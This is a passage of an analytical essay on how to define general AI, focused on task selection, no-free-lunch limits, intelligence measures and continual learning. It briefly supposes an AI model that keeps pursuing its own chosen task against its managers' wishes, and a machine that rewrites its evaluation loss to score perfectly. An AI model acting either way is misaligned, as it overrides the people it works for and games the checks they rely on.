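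These demonstrations are modest support for such a broad programme. Weng and colleagues described what SAIL could do but gave no success rates. Corridors and toys are also an obvious choice for a robot with cameras and a hand, so the programmers may have had them in mind when they wrote the program.

An experiment on ferrets has been cited as evidence that one developmental program can serve many purposes. When experimenters connected a young ferret's optic nerves to the pathway for hearing, the auditory cortex gradually took on an organization normally found in the visual cortex, and the ferret learned to perform visual tasks with it. This suggests that brain tissue follows general rules of development, but it doesn't show that the rules work for arbitrary tasks, since ferrets have always needed to see and the experiment changed only where in the brain vision was processed.

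### Unknown to the programmer, taught by people

Weng and colleagues require that tasks be unknown to the programmer, but they still expect people to select most of the robot's tasks. For example, the owner decides that the robot should learn to clean, shows it how and presses the buttons. The condition rules out a programmer who knew about the cleaning and wrote the program for it.

They do restrict how people may teach. Weng's research page at Michigan State University, *The Developmental Approach to Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, calls this restriction a closed skull. Teachers may reach the artificial brain only through its sensors and effectors (the parts that act on the world, such as a hand). They may not take out a component, assign it a role, train it separately and manually reconnect it. Under this rule, a person may type instructions to a chatbot, but a data scientist may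 not replace the hospital model's loss function.

Weng's 2008 article emphasizes who receives the task. When an engineer receives it and translates it into a program, Weng regards the engineer and the machine as joint performers and credits the engineer with the intelligence. A developmental robot receives the task directly and has to understand it itself, much as a child, not the child's parents, must understand a lesson. Weng gives the example of a household robot. Its owner could say that its goal is to do as it is told, but nobody wants to instruct it every time the doorbell rings or a child steps onto the lawn while it is mowing.

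Weng's criterion therefore concerns what the designers don't know, whereas Etzioni's warning sign concerns what the learner formulates for itself. SAIL could meet Weng's criterion without coming close to showing Etzioni's sign. If its owner pushes it down a corridor and rewards it for avoiding the walls, the owner has chosen both the task and the standard of success, even if the programmer knew nothing about the building.

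Conversely, a system can formulate its own learning problems even though its designers foresaw every one of them. Suppose engineers study the hospital for a year and identify twelve outcomes worth predicting. They write a program that checks the records each month, picks the outcome doing the most harm, decides which past patients count as cases, calculates the cost of each kind of error from the accounts, and trains a model. The program would satisfy Etzioni's description on a narrow range of tasks but fail Weng's criterion completely.

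Trane is closer to the second case than the first. Its designers could not have listed every question the language would express about every database, but they fixed the forms a question could take.

### Self-directed machine learning

*Self-directed learning* is a term from education, where it refers to people who diagnose what they need to learn, set goals, find materials and judge the results. Zhu, Wang and Xie (2022), in *Self-directed Machine Learning*, proposed handing the same responsibilities to a machine. They named five choices that human experts normally make:

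- the learning tasks;
- the data;
- the model;
- the optimization strategy, which is the procedure that adjusts the model during training;
- the evaluation metric.

AutoML already covers much of the work on models and optimization. Handing over the tasks and the metric would be new, but Zhu and colleagues mean less by "self task selection" than the name suggests. They compare it to cooking a large meal, which a person breaks down into buying ingredients, preparing them, cooking and seasoning. The machine likewise starts with an ultimate goal and divides it into smaller tasks. They write the selection as

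*S*\* = argmin over *S* ⊆ 𝒯 of *L*ₜₛ(𝒯, *S*, *E*, *B*\*)

- 𝒯 is a set of candidate tasks, and *S* is the subset that the machine selects and arranges in order.
- *E* is a written description of the application.
- *B*\* is what they call self-awareness: a record of the machine's computing power, memory and known tasks, along with knowledge about the outside world.
- *L*ₜₛ is a loss that measures how well a subset suits the application.

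The machine can vary only *S*, because the candidates and the description are inputs. A hospital that wrote "predict readmissions" as *E* would get a list of steps towards predicting readmissions, never a proposal to work on infections.

Task selection is the second of six levels. The others build the self-awareness, choose data and models, choose an optimizer, train the models, and evaluate them on a validation set. The last level also adjusts the parameters that govern the rest to reduce the validation loss. Zhu and colleagues hope that machines will eventually choose metrics adaptively or even develop new ones, but their formula keeps the validation loss function fixed while everything below it changes. This is a sensible precaution, because a machine that could also rewrite that function could get a perfect score with trivial predictions.

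In Zhu and colleagues' design for a rescue robot, the robot should work out how to open a window from what it knows about opening a door. Under the heading of self task selection, they themselves list three tasks: build a graph of similar jobs, attach a program to each job, and write a program for a new job by adapting those of its neighbours. Experts provide a small graph to start from. The optimizer comes from a list of eleven, and the metrics come from a list that includes accuracy and precision. A robot built this way would do some formulation, since it would decide which jobs are similar enough to learn from, but most of its choices would be about how to reach a goal that people had written down.

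### Anthropogenic debt

Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, uses the term *anthropogenic debt* for everything that people contribute to a model. He lists 17 human contributions to generative AI, including the training data, the number and types of network layers, the training task, human feedback, the prompt and the "selection of problems to solve". The only machine contribution he lists is gradient descent, which adjusts the model's parameters in small steps to reduce the error.

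The argument rests on the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's 1973 distinction between well-structured and ill-structured problems. A well-structured problem comes with a test for solutions, a space of possible states and a set of permitted moves. Chess has all three, and so does the readmission problem once the data scientists have formulated it. An ill-structured problem lacks them. For example, people who want to protect Venice from the sea can raise the city, put barriers across the entrances to the lagoon or try to reduce the carbon in the atmosphere, and much of the difficulty is deciding which of these problems to solve. Roitblat holds that when AI seems to solve an ill-structured problem, people have usually turned it into a well-structured one first. General intelligence would require a system to do the whole task itself, from conceiving the problem to checking the solution.

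One of Roitblat's examples is a 2024 trial of medical diagnosis that compared a language model working alone with doctors, some of whom could use the same model. The researchers had spent considerable time refining the model's prompt, while the doctors who could use it wrote their prompts in a few minutes. Roitblat attributes the difference in results to the prompt, and therefore to the people who wrote it. He is right that "alone" was misleading, but a poor model would not have diagnosed well with any prompt, so the result depended on both the prompt and the model.

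Roitblat also discusses problems that become easy after a flash of insight. In one example, two red squares are removed from opposite corners of a chequered board, leaving 32 black squares and 30 red ones. Can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62 squares? A computer could try one arrangement after another, but it doesn't need to, because each domino covers one black square and one red, so the dominoes can't cover unequal numbers of each. Roitblat treats this kind of reorganization as part of what people do for machines. Finding the argument is a real intellectual achievement, but it doesn't change the question, so a system that found it by itself would still not have chosen its own task, only the method.

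The list is a useful inventory, but its length is a poor measure of progress towards task selection. Zoph and Le's controller already made choices about network layers, and other software can search for training settings or improve prompts. If programs took over all of these, the list of human contributions would shrink from 17 items to a handful, and people might still select every problem. The machine's single entry is also misleading, because it describes how training changes a network but leaves out what the trained network can do. By the same accounting, we would credit a surgeon only with some changes in the connections between her neurons, and credit evolution and medical school with the rest of the operation.

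### Four questions for hard cases

Considering the contributions separately is more informative than combining them. Most of the disagreements among the writers above concern four questions.

| Case | Who picked the task? | Who defined success? | Who supplied the data or surroundings? | Did the makers foresee it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pupil learning long division | The school | The teacher | The school | The parents did; evolution has no foresight |
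| An infant dropping a spoon again and again | The infant | The infant, if anyone | The parents | The parents did, roughly |
| AutoML on the hospital's data | The managers | Managers and data scientists | The hospital | The software's authors did not |
| An AI assistant told to "do something useful" with the hospital's data | The assistant, within the request | The user, without spelling it out | The hospital | The developers foresaw such requests but probably not this task |

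The first three questions have nearly the same answers for the pupil and AutoML, which counts against treating a human-chosen task as proof that no general intelligence is at work. The pupil and AutoML differ in what they can do on other occasions. A pupil who learns division because a teacher insists may teach herself to skateboard that evening. Premise 2 is therefore more plausible as a claim about an ability than about every act of learning. On this reading, a general learner must be able to settle what a task is, though other people may often do it instead.

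The programmers who wrote Auto-WEKA knew nothing about this hospital or its readmissions, so in one sense the task was unknown to them. The same is true of anyone who writes general-purpose software, including the first spreadsheets. Weng's other conditions exclude AutoML because the data scientists receive the task, understand it and pass it on as a target and a loss function, whereas SAIL has to take it in through its cameras and buttons.

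The column also leaves unclear who made the pupil. Weng names the parents, the genome and the environment in which the child grows up as the constructors of a human being. Most parents know before a child is born that the child will have to learn arithmetic, but they build nothing into the child for that purpose. This matters more than what they knew, so the useful form of the fourth question is whether the makers prepared the system for the task.

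An infant who keeps dropping a spoon is the clearest case of a learner that nobody instructs. It is less clear that she has a task, because a task needs a standard of success. She may be testing whether the spoon falls every time, enjoying the noise, or seeing how often her father will pick it up. If dropping the spoon has no standard of success, then some of the freest learning people do involves no task selection, and a definition built around tasks will miss it.

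Suppose the assistant looks through the records, finds that infections have doubled and trains a model to predict them. It has formulated a learning problem itself, since nobody mentioned infections or defined a case or a measure of error. To find out whether it has also set its own goal, the managers could tell it that they would have preferred shorter waiting times. If it simply switches to waiting times, its goal was always to be useful to them, and it chose infections as a guess about what they would find useful. If it carries on with infections against their wishes, it is acting on a goal that they did not give it, although that goal might still have come from its training.

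### Drives that come from outside

That last possibility leads to an objection that applies to people as well. Etzioni compared machine learning to baby penguins, whose parents catch, digest and regurgitate the fish for them. *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"* replies that its writer's own education involved much more spoon-feeding than GPT-2's training. Evolution has also given people things they did not work out for themselves. The teenager who wants to drive wants independence from her parents, but she presumably did not invent that wish, and society taught her that a driving licence would provide it. If her ends came from outside, it seems unfair to fault a machine because its ends did too.

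A defender of Etzioni could answer that evolution does not plan for tasks, whereas engineers do. This difference is real, but it helps Weng more than Etzioni, because it concerns what the makers prepared for, and engineers can also be ignorant of the tasks their systems will take on. Weng even allows that a robot's developmental program might come from artificial evolution. None of this shows that any of the teenager's goals originated with her.

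Another answer is that people revise their ends. Weng describes a man who gives up a trip to the gym after witnessing a hit-and-run accident, and notes that a college student's goals differ greatly from a three-year-old's. But the man presumably stopped because he already cared more about injured strangers than about exercise. He ranked two existing ends under new circumstances. That ability is useful, but it does not create an end from nothing, and a machine with several broad purposes could have it too.

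So setting ends, in the sense of having purposes with no outside source, cannot be a requirement for general intelligence, because people would fail it. Formulating the problem can still be one. The teenager's wish for independence contains nothing about parallel parking, side mirrors or weekend practice, and neither evolution nor her upbringing worked out for her how to get from that wish to those specifics. She had to do that herself, wherever the wish came from. AutoML starts only after somebody has formulated the problem.

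The objection also allows for systems that choose means, infer goals or generate their own practice, since a system can do any of these without an end of its own. These abilities are less relevant to premise 2 because each can occur when somebody else has already decided what the system should ultimately achieve and how to measure it.

The vaguer the purpose, the more a system must decide when it formulates the problem. A system told to reduce readmissions must decide the period, the patients and how much each kind of error matters, but somebody has already chosen the general task. A system told to make the hospital's patients healthier must also choose between readmissions, infections and waiting times, so formulating the problem includes choosing the task. Etzioni's warning sign is impressive only when the purpose is this vague. Even then, a system might succeed because its makers had prepared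 it for hospitals, which is how the program with twelve outcomes succeeds. Premise 1 excludes that case by requiring tasks that the makers did not foresee, so the argument needs Weng's condition as well as Etzioni's.

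## Which tasks "arbitrary" covers, and whether learning them defines general AI

Weng's condition excludes tasks that the system's makers prepared for, but it doesn't specify which other tasks a general system must be able to learn. People who make the claim often say "arbitrary" tasks, but if that means every possible task, no machine or person could meet the requirement.

### Why no learner can succeed at every task

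The obstacle to learning arbitrary tasks is the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and others published in the 1990s. *Taking the Human out of Learning Applications* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) explains that, under this theorem, all learning algorithms have the same error rate on new cases when the data contain no noise and the rate is averaged over all possible tasks. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), a survey of the mathematics of machine learning, notes that no algorithm beats random guessing on this average.

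A small example shows why. Suppose the hospital sorts patients into three groups: those with no earlier admissions, one, and two or more. Everyone in a group has the same outcome, 1 if they return and 0 if they don't, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible tasks. A program sees the outcomes of the first two groups and has to predict the third. Learner A assumes that the third group will have the same outcome as the second, while Learner B assumes it will have the opposite outcome.

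| Outcomes of the three groups | A predicts for the third | B predicts for the third | Who is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | A |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | B |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | B |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | A |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | A |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | B |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | B |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | A |

Each learner is right on four of the eight tasks, and no other rule would do better. For any first two outcomes, exactly two tasks fit, one with 0 as the third outcome and one with 1, so any prediction is right for one task and wrong for the other.

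The tie disappears when some tasks are more likely than others. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses a learner's performance as an inner product, the sum of its score on each task times that task's probability. If all eight tasks are equally likely, A and B both get 1/2. If having more earlier admissions never makes a return less likely, only four tasks remain (0, 0, 0; 0, 0, 1; 0, 1, 1; and 1, 1, 1). When these four are equally likely, A gets 3/4 and B gets 1/4, only because A's assumption suits these tasks.

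Wolpert concluded that, averaged over all tasks, choosing the candidate with the highest cross-validation error works as well as choosing the one with the lowest. Auto-WEKA compares its candidates by cross-validation. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, reject the sceptical conclusion that no algorithm is justified. They argue that the theorem treats algorithms as if they used only data, whereas many standard algorithms also take a model, a set of assumptions about the problem, and can be justified relative to that model. This is a good answer for the hospital, where doctors know that past admissions matter, but it is less satisfactory for a general learner, because someone or something has to supply suitable assumptions for a task that nobody foresaw.

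Yao and colleagues think that real tasks are probably only a narrow part of the possible ones, and they are surely right. Ten yes-or-no facts about each patient give 1,024 kinds of patient, and there are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to assign a yes-or-no outcome to every kind, each of which is a possible task. Nearly all of these tasks have no pattern, so neither a machine nor a doctor could learn them, and nobody has a reason to.

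So "arbitrary" is better read as a condition on who chooses the task. Someone other than the system's makers may pick any task from some range, without warning them, and the system must be able to learn it. The difficulty is specifying that range.

### Weighting tasks by their simplicity

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter kept nearly every task but gave the simple ones more weight. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they started from an informal definition distilled from some seventy others: intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. Their measure of the intelligence of an agent *π* is

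*Υ*(*π*) = the sum, over all *μ* in *E*, of 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*μ*, *π*)

- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment *μ* on a chosen computer, the reference machine.
- *V*(*μ*, *π*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.

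Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter defended this with Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation of the data is preferable. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives the first four numbers, but its fifth is 58. The no-free-lunch average counts the two continuations equally, whereas Legg and Hutter's weights count the simpler one more, which gives an advantage to an agent that looks for simple patterns.

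In an invented example with only three environments, the specialist is a chess program, and the simple learner records which actions have worked before.

| Environment | Bits | Weight | Specialist's reward | Simple learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game with one rule | 2 | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Game with two rules | 4 | 1/16 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Chess | 10 | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 |

The specialist scores about 0.03 and the simple learner about 0.24. Legg and Hutter likewise ranked Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a program that keeps a table of past rewards, takes the most promising action 90 percent of the time and acts at random otherwise.

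But the ranking depends on the reference machine. If another machine had a built-in instruction for chess, chess might take 1 bit to describe, and the two simple games 7 and 9 bits. The same specialist would then score about 0.50 and the same learner about 0.007. Legg and Hutter knew that changing the machine can alter description lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, which they expected to be small for reasonable machines. But the description length is an exponent in a task's weight, so even five more bits divide the weight by 32.

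For any given machine, the agent with the highest possible score is that machine's version of AIXI, a theoretical ideal that no computer could run. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter himself proved that a version of AIXI defined for one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on another. They also proved that any policy a computer can run can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on a suitably chosen machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) mentions a partial remedy, which is to choose the weights so that an agent acting at random always scores one half. This fixes one point on the scale but does not determine the order of the other agents.

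The measure also cannot be computed exactly, because no program can find *K* for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls it unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Legg and Hutter accepted this limitation and said they were defining intelligence, not designing a test. They were also unsure whether people would score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialized for human senses.

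A further limitation, which matters more for the claim about task selection, is that every environment in *E* comes with its own reward. Legg and Hutter compared this to training an animal with treats, where the animal has to discover which trick earns the treat but the trainer has chosen the trick. An agent could therefore get a very high score without formulating any problem of the kind the hospital's managers face.

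### What a person could learn

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) argued that skill at a task reveals little about intelligence, because developers can raise it as far as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, allowing for its prior knowledge, its experience and how hard it is to generalize from these to new situations. Suppose two programs predict hospital readmissions equally well, one after seeing 200 patients and the other after seeing 200,000. If they began with the same knowledge, Chollet would call the first more intelligent. If the first began with rules that doctors had written for it, he might call the second more intelligent.

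This also explains why playing chess well is evidence of intelligence in a person but not in Deep Blue. A strong human player must have learned chess, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn much else. Deep Blue's engineers had done the corresponding work for it. People in AI often complain that critics change the standard whenever a machine masters something new. Chollet replies that no single skill was ever the right standard, unless the skill is learning new tasks across a broad range.

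Chollet's definition comes closer to the claim than Legg and Hutter's, because it discounts whatever a system's developers supplied. TabPFN, for instance, can learn to predict outcomes from a small table of patients, but it looks less efficient once one counts the artificial tables its developers trained it on. Chollet's definition still doesn't specify the range of tasks, however. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded to run tests of general intelligence, uses a human standard to set that range. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines general AI by the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

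Defining "arbitrary" tasks as "whatever a human can learn" excludes the patternless tasks that made the literal reading unworkable, and researchers can check whether a task qualifies by giving it to people. The definition also includes jobs that do not exist yet, for which no developer can prepare a system in detail. But "a human" is imprecise. No single person could learn everything that humans have learned, and most people could not become concert pianists or research mathematicians with any amount of practice. A fairer range is what a capable adult could learn to a working standard if they put in the time, excluding tasks that need a human body. This range is a minimum, so a system that can also learn things people cannot still qualifies.

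The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) expresses doubt that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of it. Premise 1 doesn't depend on that reduction, because it states only that a general system must be able to learn unforeseen tasks, whatever else it must be able to do.

### Definitions by performance

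Other definitions concern what a system can do, regardless of how it learned to do it. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes general AI as highly autonomous systems that are better than people at most "economically valuable work". A company could in principle meet that standard by training a system on each valuable job separately.

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades systems by how they compare with skilled adults. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult over a wide range of non-physical tasks, and higher levels correspond to higher percentiles. A separate scale grades autonomy, from a tool under full human control to an agent that acts alone. Like Etzioni, Morris and colleagues distinguish capability from autonomy, but they conclude instead that a system can reach a high level of general AI even if people use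 it as a tool and choose everything it works on. The range of tasks includes learning new skills, so the levels don't measure only existing ones.

Performance and learning are hard to separate when nobody knows the tasks in advance. Legg and Hutter noted in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* that an agent must learn and adapt to do well across possibilities that cannot be fully anticipated. Definitions based on performance and those based on learning lead to different conclusions mainly when the list of tasks is known and fixed.

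### Ten abilities and a zero for memory

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed recent attempt to turn a definition of general AI into a score. It defines general AI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, it borrows from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. It divides intelligence into ten components, each worth 10 percent of the score, and adapts tests designed for people.

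| Component | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognizing letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Novel problems that habit cannot solve | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
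| Long-term memory storage | Learning and keeping new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total, in percent | | 27 | 57 |

The models scored zero for memory storage on everyday tasks like recalling the name of someone met yesterday, summarizing the end of a novel draft from the day before, or formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Khoja, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, and Hiscott attribute the zeros to the models being frozen after training. A model can appear to remember a long document while it is in the input, but it retains nothing for the next session. Hendrycks and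 colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and expect this one to fail on tasks where context builds up over days or weeks.

The total can hide such a gap. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system could score 90 percent with no long-term memory storage. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, questions whether such a system could be called generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the same results with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, so that one score near zero pulls the whole result down. GPT-5's average across four kinds of working memory, for example, drops from 43.8 to 1.9. Choosing between the two averages means deciding whether strength in one ability can make up for the absence of another. For general intelligence, it often can't, just as knowing a lot of history doesn't help a bookkeeper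 who forgets every new instruction by morning.

Khoja estimates a 50 percent chance that a model will score above 95 percent by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. Meeting his threshold requires learning, because the score has ten equal components and a system with a zero for memory storage cannot exceed 90 percent. He and Hiscott think memory storage needs a research breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models, while ordinary engineering will probably be enough for the other components.

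In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the scores don't show how later models would do. The weights will stay relevant for longer. The adaptation item is a small test of goal inference, in which a system must work out an unstated sorting rule when told only whether each attempt was right. It counts for 1 percent of the total, and GPT-5 scored zero on it. In the planning item, the examiner gives the goal and the system has to find a route to it. None of the ten components tests whether a system can take a vague purpose and decide what would count as achieving it, so even a perfect score would leave premise 2 untested.

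Hendrycks and colleagues separate general intelligence from economic value. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered defining general AI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

### Could a system that learns nothing be general?

A system that can do nearly every present-day job as well as the average professional, but whose skills never change after release, would probably be general AI by OpenAI's definition. It might show very little intelligence by Chollet's definition, since its makers could have given it every skill through training data. If such a system is general AI, premise 1 is false.

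The description is less coherent than it looks, because learning is part of most jobs. A nurse who moves to a new ward has to find out where the equipment is, which doctors want to be called at night and what the patients are worried about. An accountant who could not learn new standards would not keep the job. A system that learned nothing could do many of the *tasks* in these jobs, if each one was short and self-contained, but it could not do the jobs as well as the people who hold them.

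Suppose the defender accepts this and claims only that the system can do every short task that people do today. The system's range then shrinks as the world changes. If, for illustration, 2 percent of the tasks changed each month, it could still do about 48 percent of them after three years (0.98³⁶). Any steady rate of change eventually has this effect. Legg and Hutter made the point with chess: if someone altered the rules, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

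The company that makes the system could retrain it every few months. The system would then keep learning new tasks, but only together with the company, whose staff notice what has changed, collect examples and decide what counts as a good result. Weng would call the staff and the system joint performers.

People with severe amnesia complicate the argument. Some cannot form lasting memories of new facts and events, yet they reason and converse normally, and nobody concludes that they have lost their general intelligence. They can still learn in the short run. Such a patient can be taught a simple card game and play it that afternoon, even if he has no memory of it the next day. This suggests that general intelligence needs new learning to last as long as the task requires, which may be ten minutes or ten months. A score of zero for long-term storage therefore rules out many tasks but not all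 learning. Whether today's models learn when they use information in their input depends on what counts as learning.

Premise 1 holds up as a claim about what makes a system *general*, but a system can be important without being general in this sense. A frozen system that could do even half of today's office tasks would transform the labour market and could do serious harm, so an economist would have good reason to prefer OpenAI's definition.

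### Is choosing what to learn enough?

Premise 4 is the converse claim that a system that set its own tasks over a wide range would be general AI or close to it. Young children and animals are hard cases for this premise. A kitten that stalks a ball of wool has picked something to practise and adjusts its pounce after each miss. A one-year-old who wants a biscuit from a high table may try reaching, then climbing, then pulling the tablecloth. Nobody gave her the target, gathered examples for her or scored her attempts, so she does much of what Etzioni said machines could not do, but neither she nor the kitten could work out why patients return to a hospital.

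A defender might answer that the child is generally intelligent, since in thirty years she could be running the hospital. That is a reasonable view of the child, and a machine with the same ability to develop would be an extraordinary achievement. But it could not yet learn an adult's work in the time an adult needs. An adult can learn to drive in a few dozen hours because she already understands roads, other people and instructions. A general AI should therefore be compared with an adult who has this head start, on the range of tasks it can learn, how fast it learns them and how well it ends up doing them.

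| Learner | Range | Speed | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitten at play | Narrow | Fast | High, for a cat |
| One-year-old child | Wide, but only over many years | Slow | Far below an adult's |
| Search through every possible program | Any task with answers that a computer can check | Hopeless except for the shortest programs | Perfect, eventually |
| Quick beginner | Wide | Fast | Never beyond a novice's |
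| Capable adult | Wide | Fast enough to change jobs | Good enough to be useful |

Exhaustive search is the clearest example of a method that can solve a wide range of tasks, but only very slowly. A computer can list all programs in order of length and test each one against a verifier, a procedure that decides whether an answer is correct. If the shortest program that works is 100 bits long, there are about 10³⁰ programs of that length to test. At a trillion tests a second, this would take 40 billion years, roughly three times the age of the universe. Nobody would call this general intelligence, even though it could eventually solve almost any task whose answers can be checked.

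The agent that learns faster can also end up at a lower level of performance. Legg and Hutter describe one agent that quickly finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 in every round. Another explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 every time. After 100 rounds, the first has about 90 and the second has 36. The second catches up at round 640 and stays ahead from then on. Which of them learns better depends on how long the task will last, so combining speed and level into a single number requires some assumption about that length.

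With these additions, a system meets the threshold for a general learner if, given almost any purpose that a capable adult could learn to serve, it can work out the details of the task and learn to do it about as well as that adult would after a similar amount of experience. This includes purposes its makers did not prepare it for.

"Almost any" allows for some failures, since every learner's assumptions suit some tasks better than others, and people have blind spots too. Someone else may give the system its purpose, just as someone else gives the manager or the teacher theirs. But the system's makers must not step in to choose the target, prepare the data or retrain the system when the purpose changes. AutoML does not meet this condition, however good its search is.

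On this version, premise 4 is nearly true by definition, because anything that can learn almost everything an adult can has roughly the breadth of human ability. That makes the premise harder to dispute but less useful for the early warning Etzioni wanted. A machine that formulated its own learning problems in only one field, such as hospital administration, would probably appear sooner. But it would be a weaker sign of general AI, since the child with the biscuit can do something similar decades before being able to run a hospital.

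## When a change in behaviour counts as learning

A language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, usually stay fixed after release. Yet the model may do a job much better at the end of a long session than at the start. Whether this improvement counts as learning matters for premise 1, because a system that can't learn after release can't learn a task its developers did not foresee.

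Suppose an office assistant built on such a model starts work at a law firm on Monday. The firm files contracts by the client's industry instead of its name, adds a letter for the partner in charge, and keeps everything from before 2015 in an archive with different codes. Nobody tells the assistant any of this. It needs fifteen searches to find the first contract, but by the afternoon it has worked out the system and needs two. On Friday, a lawyer asks for a contract that nobody requested on Monday.

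### Four places to keep the filing rules

| Place | What happens on Monday | What happens on Friday | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A short round of training adjusts the model to the filing rules | The assistant finds the contract without looking anything up | Training can damage what the model knew before |
| Current input | The day's searches and results pile up in the conversation | It finds the contract if Monday's conversation is still open, and otherwise starts again | Inputs have a maximum length, and a new session begins empty |
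| Stored notes or code | The assistant writes down the rules, or writes a small search program | It reads the notes or runs the program | The notes may be wrong or out of date |
| Successor model | The developer saves the day's records for later training | The assistant starts again, though a new model may know the rules months later | The assistant that did the work never improves |

The lawyer might notice no difference between the first three on Friday. Mitchell's definition of learning doesn't distinguish between them either, because it requires only that performance improve with experience. The successor model differs because engineers decide which records to keep and how to train on them, and the improvement appears in another system.

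*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, has a compact formula for all of these:

(*θ*ₙ₊₁, *s*ₙ₊₁) = *U*ₙ(*θ*ₙ, *s*ₙ, *e*ₙ)

- *θ* is the model's weights.
- *s* is whatever the harness keeps. The harness is the software around a model that passes it observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions.
- *e* is the experience available for learning, such as Monday's searches and their results.
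- *U* is the procedure that turns the old weights and notes into new ones.

If the weights are frozen, *θ* stays the same, so any learning has to be a change in *s*. The formula doesn't specify who carries out *U*. The assistant does when it writes its own notes, but producing a successor model takes a team of engineers.

### Learning as the engineers' job

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that engineers do nearly all of the learning for AI models, which "learn essentially nothing" once deployed. A toddler with a new toy may try it out at random, copy another child, follow a parent's instructions or imagine what else it could do, and she switches between these without help. In AI, each way of learning has its own data and training procedure, and people decide the order. Developers of language models, for example, run a huge stage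 of next-word prediction and then a separate stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback. When the finished model no longer suits its surroundings, experts build another one.

Dupoux and colleagues describe this as outsourcing learning to human experts. They don't think more training data will solve the problem, since real life keeps changing and always contains cases that the data lacked, as the law firm's codes probably would be. Current systems, in their view, lack three abilities found across the animal kingdom: choosing their own training data, switching between ways of learning, and sensing how well they are doing. Their proposed design has three parts:

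- System A learns from observation. It predicts one part of its input from another, such as the next moments of a video from the earlier ones.
- System B learns from action. It tries things and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward over time.
- System M is a controller. It monitors a few internal signals, such as prediction error and uncertainty, and switches the flow of data between A, B and a memory of past episodes.

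A and B make up for each other's weaknesses. System A cannot choose what to look at next, and it has difficulty telling causes from correlations. System B can find new solutions but often needs a huge number of attempts. A can give B a compact description of the situation and a forecast of what each action would do, and B can collect the data A needs. At the law firm, A would learn regularities by watching where colleagues put documents, and B would try searches. If a reliable search suddenly failed, the jump in prediction error could lead M to switch from routine retrieval to exploring or watching a colleague.

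System M does not change during the agent's life. To obtain a good one, Dupoux and colleagues propose an optimization at two levels, modelled on development and evolution:

- Inner loop: (*A*ᵢ₊₁, *B*ᵢ₊₁) = Update(*M*, *A*ᵢ, *B*ᵢ, *Env*)
- Outer loop: find the *φ* that minimizes ℒ(*A*₀ … *A*ₖ, *B*₀ … *B*ₖ), where (*A*₀, *B*₀, *M*) = Init(*φ*)

Here *φ* corresponds to the genome and determines the controller and the state of A and B at "birth". In the inner loop, A and B learn from an environment *Env* under M's direction. After *K* steps, the agent's life ends and the fitness function ℒ scores it. The outer loop uses the scores of many lives to improve *φ*. Each life gives the outer loop only one data point, so the search might need millions of simulated lives. Dupoux and colleagues propose a blueprint but report no experiments, and they think broad autonomous learning is probably decades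 away.

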